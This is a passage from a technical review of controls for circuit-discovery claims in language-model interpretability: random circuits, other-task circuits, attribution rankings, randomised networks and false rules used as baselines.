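The circuits did much better against random ones. Shi and colleagues built 100 random circuits at each of several sizes by joining random paths from input to output, and tested whether the published circuit was more faithful than at least 90 per cent of them. The two circuits in GPT-2 small passed even when the random circuits had 90 per cent of the model's edges. But even a random circuit that large is a weak comparison, because it probably lacks edges that the behaviour needs. If a behaviour needs 50 particular edges, a random 90 per cent of the model's edges includes all of them only about 0.5 per cent of the time.

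Knocking out any of the four circuits did significantly more damage than knocking out a random circuit of the same size drawn from the rest of the model. This was not always true when the random circuits could also include edges from the published circuit. When the replacement values came from altered prompts, knocking out the whole model had less effect than knocking out only the indirect-object or years circuit. This pattern disappeared with zero ablation, so it probably reflects the replacement values more than the circuits.

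Both circuits were far better than random sets in these tests, but they were still larger than they needed to be. About half the edges could be removed from the years circuit, and about a fifth from the indirect-object circuit, with little loss of faithfulness.

### Circuits that serve every task

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, added circuits from other tasks as a control. They tested five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, indirect-object identification, multiple-choice questions about colours, and easy and hard science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the top 10 per cent of attention heads and feed-forward blocks by attribution score. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected for at least half of its prompts.

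They set the circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts. For comparison, they ablated a random set from outside the circuit with the same number of heads and the same number of blocks. Their measure of necessity is

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

If accuracy is 0.8 in the intact model, 0.6 with the random set removed and 0.2 with the circuit removed, necessity is (0.6 − 0.2)/0.8, or 0.5. Subtracting the effect of the random set matters because removing any large set of components is likely to lower accuracy somewhat.

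Necessity was clearly positive for every task except Boolean logic. But ablating another task's circuit did about as much damage as ablating the task's own. With integrated gradients, removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than removing the other tasks' circuits did. With RelP, the gap was 5.4 points. The important components in these circuits are mostly ones that are necessary for many tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six integrated-gradients circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were feed-forward blocks.

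The method affected the circuits more than the task did. Circuits for two different tasks, both found with integrated gradients, had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. Circuits for the same task, one found with integrated gradients and the other with RelP, had an average index of 0.23.

Matching the random set by type can also be hard. In the two Gemma models, feed-forward blocks made up 93.5 and 98.5 per cent of the integrated-gradients circuits. Each layer has only one such block, so a circuit that includes most of them leaves few for the random set.

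Neuron circuits were much more specific, with gaps of 29.4 points for integrated gradients and 26.8 for RelP. The exception was the indirect-object task, where ablating the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. However, the selected neurons varied greatly between prompts. The task's circuit typically covered only about 4 per cent of the neurons selected for an individual prompt, compared with 78 to 89 per cent for heads and blocks. A neuron circuit assembled this way can therefore be small even if each prompt needs many neurons, because the prompts share few of them. Preliminary results for sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B were similar to those for neurons.

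### Plain rankings as a control

A new method for finding circuits should also beat simpler methods at the same size. The result of pruning an attribution graph depends on the chosen thresholds, so *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) prunes the same graph with several combinations of thresholds and keeps only the edges that survive every time. This consensus circuit has about a fortieth as many edges as all the pruned graphs combined.

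Parekh compared the consensus circuit with two sets of edges of the same size from the combined graphs, one containing the most influential edges and the other random edges. In Gemma-2-2B, with five combinations of thresholds, the consensus circuit beat the influential edges on 30 of 50 prompts but the random edges on only 20. With nine combinations, it beat the influential edges on 47 prompts and the random edges on 37. In Llama-3.2-1B, it beat the random edges on all 20 prompts.

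The Gemma results are hard to reconcile with the stated measure, influence retained, which is the chosen edges' share of the total absolute edge weight. The consensus circuit retains about 80 per cent, while a random fortieth of the edges should retain around a fortieth, so the random edges should almost never beat the consensus circuit. Either the comparison used a different measure or it contains an error, and influence retained is in any case only a graph statistic.

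Parekh found clearer evidence by experimenting on the model itself. On 20 prompts, he replaced the activations of the circuit's nodes with their values from a prompt with a different answer, and measured how far the output moved towards that answer. Replacing the consensus nodes moved it by 19.4, compared with 6.8 for an equal number of random nodes and 1.6 for an equal number of nodes with similar influence. Replacing all the nodes in the combined graphs moved it by 34.2. The nodes matched on influence should have had more effect than the random ones, but they had less, so the order of strength in the table is only a rule of thumb.

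*Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) used influence as a control more directly. The method edits a single fact in Gemma-2-2B, for example moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, and compares the attribution graphs from before and after the edit. Features that appear after the edit should promote the new answer, and features that disappear should have supported the old one. To test this, Friedman and Song changed the activations of groups of these features in the unedited model. They compared each group with groups of the same size chosen at random, by activation, or by influence in the whole graph.

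The selected features clearly beat the random and activation-ranked ones, but the comparison with influence-ranked features was mixed. The table gives the median change in the relevant answer's logit, measured relative to the average logit, for the top 5 per cent of features over 24 edits. The filter removes features whose change was no larger than is typical on prompts about unrelated facts.

| Aim | Filter | Circuit-Diff | Influence ranking |
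|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the new answer | No | +9.98 | +5.90 |
| Raise the new answer | Yes | +8.16 | +4.94 |
| Lower the old answer | No | −42.4 | −41.3 |
| Lower the old answer | Yes | −24.8 | −35.3 |

The edit helps find features that can introduce the new answer. Ranking by influence works as well or better for suppressing the old answer, and it doesn't require editing the model. Compared only with random sets, Circuit-Diff would have looked successful at both.

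### The same search with nothing to find

The controls so far compare the finished circuit with other sets. A stronger control repeats the whole search in a setting where it shouldn't find a mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends doing this with randomised networks, which have the same architecture as the trained model but random weights. The p-value formula stays the same, except that each randomised network replaces a random set. With twenty networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048.

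A search that tries 1,000 sets can find one that scores well by chance. Rerunning the search on every randomised network accounts for this, because the search has the same opportunity to find such a set each time. The trained model gets a small p-value only if the search does better on it than on networks without the mechanism.

The paper demonstrates the test on probes of the language model BERT, using 100 randomised copies of the model to measure how much the trained layers add. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did better than chance at every layer, but were not statistically distinguishable from probes on the randomised copies at any layer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the randomised copies. The other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is already in the vectors for individual words and survives a pass through random layers.

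An untrained network doesn't perform the behaviour, so when this control is applied to circuits, m(model) and m(nothing) are nearly equal and the faithfulness formula divides by a number close to zero. Researchers would have to compare raw accuracy or logit differences instead. They could also use a milder control from the paper's list, such as randomising only one block, using a partly trained model or shuffling the labels.

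Testing a false rule in the trained model avoids this difficulty and suits learned masks especially well. In the replication of weight-sparse circuits, the mask for the nonsense rule needed about three times as many nodes as the mask for the real pronoun task. The two masks performed similarly, so the comparison can support a claim about size. But one false rule can't give a p below 0.5, because the formula becomes (1 + 0)/2. If 19 false rules of similar difficulty all needed larger circuits than the real rule, p would be 0.05.

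Matched-size sets are still needed when a study uses a randomised network as a control. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) compared the wiring of an insect larva's brain with randomly rewired versions that preserved the number and strength of connections. One region stood out against the rewired versions, but arbitrary sets of neurons of the same size stood out just as often, and the paper withdrew its claim about the region.

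### Controls for a size claim

Researchers who claim that 200 neurons reproduce a behaviour with a faithfulness of 0.9 should first report the scores of at least 99 random sets of 200 active neurons from the same layers. The circuit will probably beat all of them, so these scores mainly show whether the test is too easy. If random sets also score 0.9, attention or some other part of the model that stayed on is probably producing the behaviour.

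The researchers should then measure how many neurons a plain attribution ranking needs to reach 0.9 under the same ablation. If it needs 220, the new method is only slightly better, however badly random sets do. Ablating circuits of 200 neurons from several other tasks would show whether the circuit is specific to this task. All these tests need prompts that were not used in the search.

If the search trained a mask, it should also be run on false rules with the same settings and number of attempts. If the masks for false rules need 2,000 neurons to do as well as the circuit, the circuit's size of 200 neurons is evidence about the model. If they need only 250, that size mostly reflects what the search can build from 458,752 neurons.
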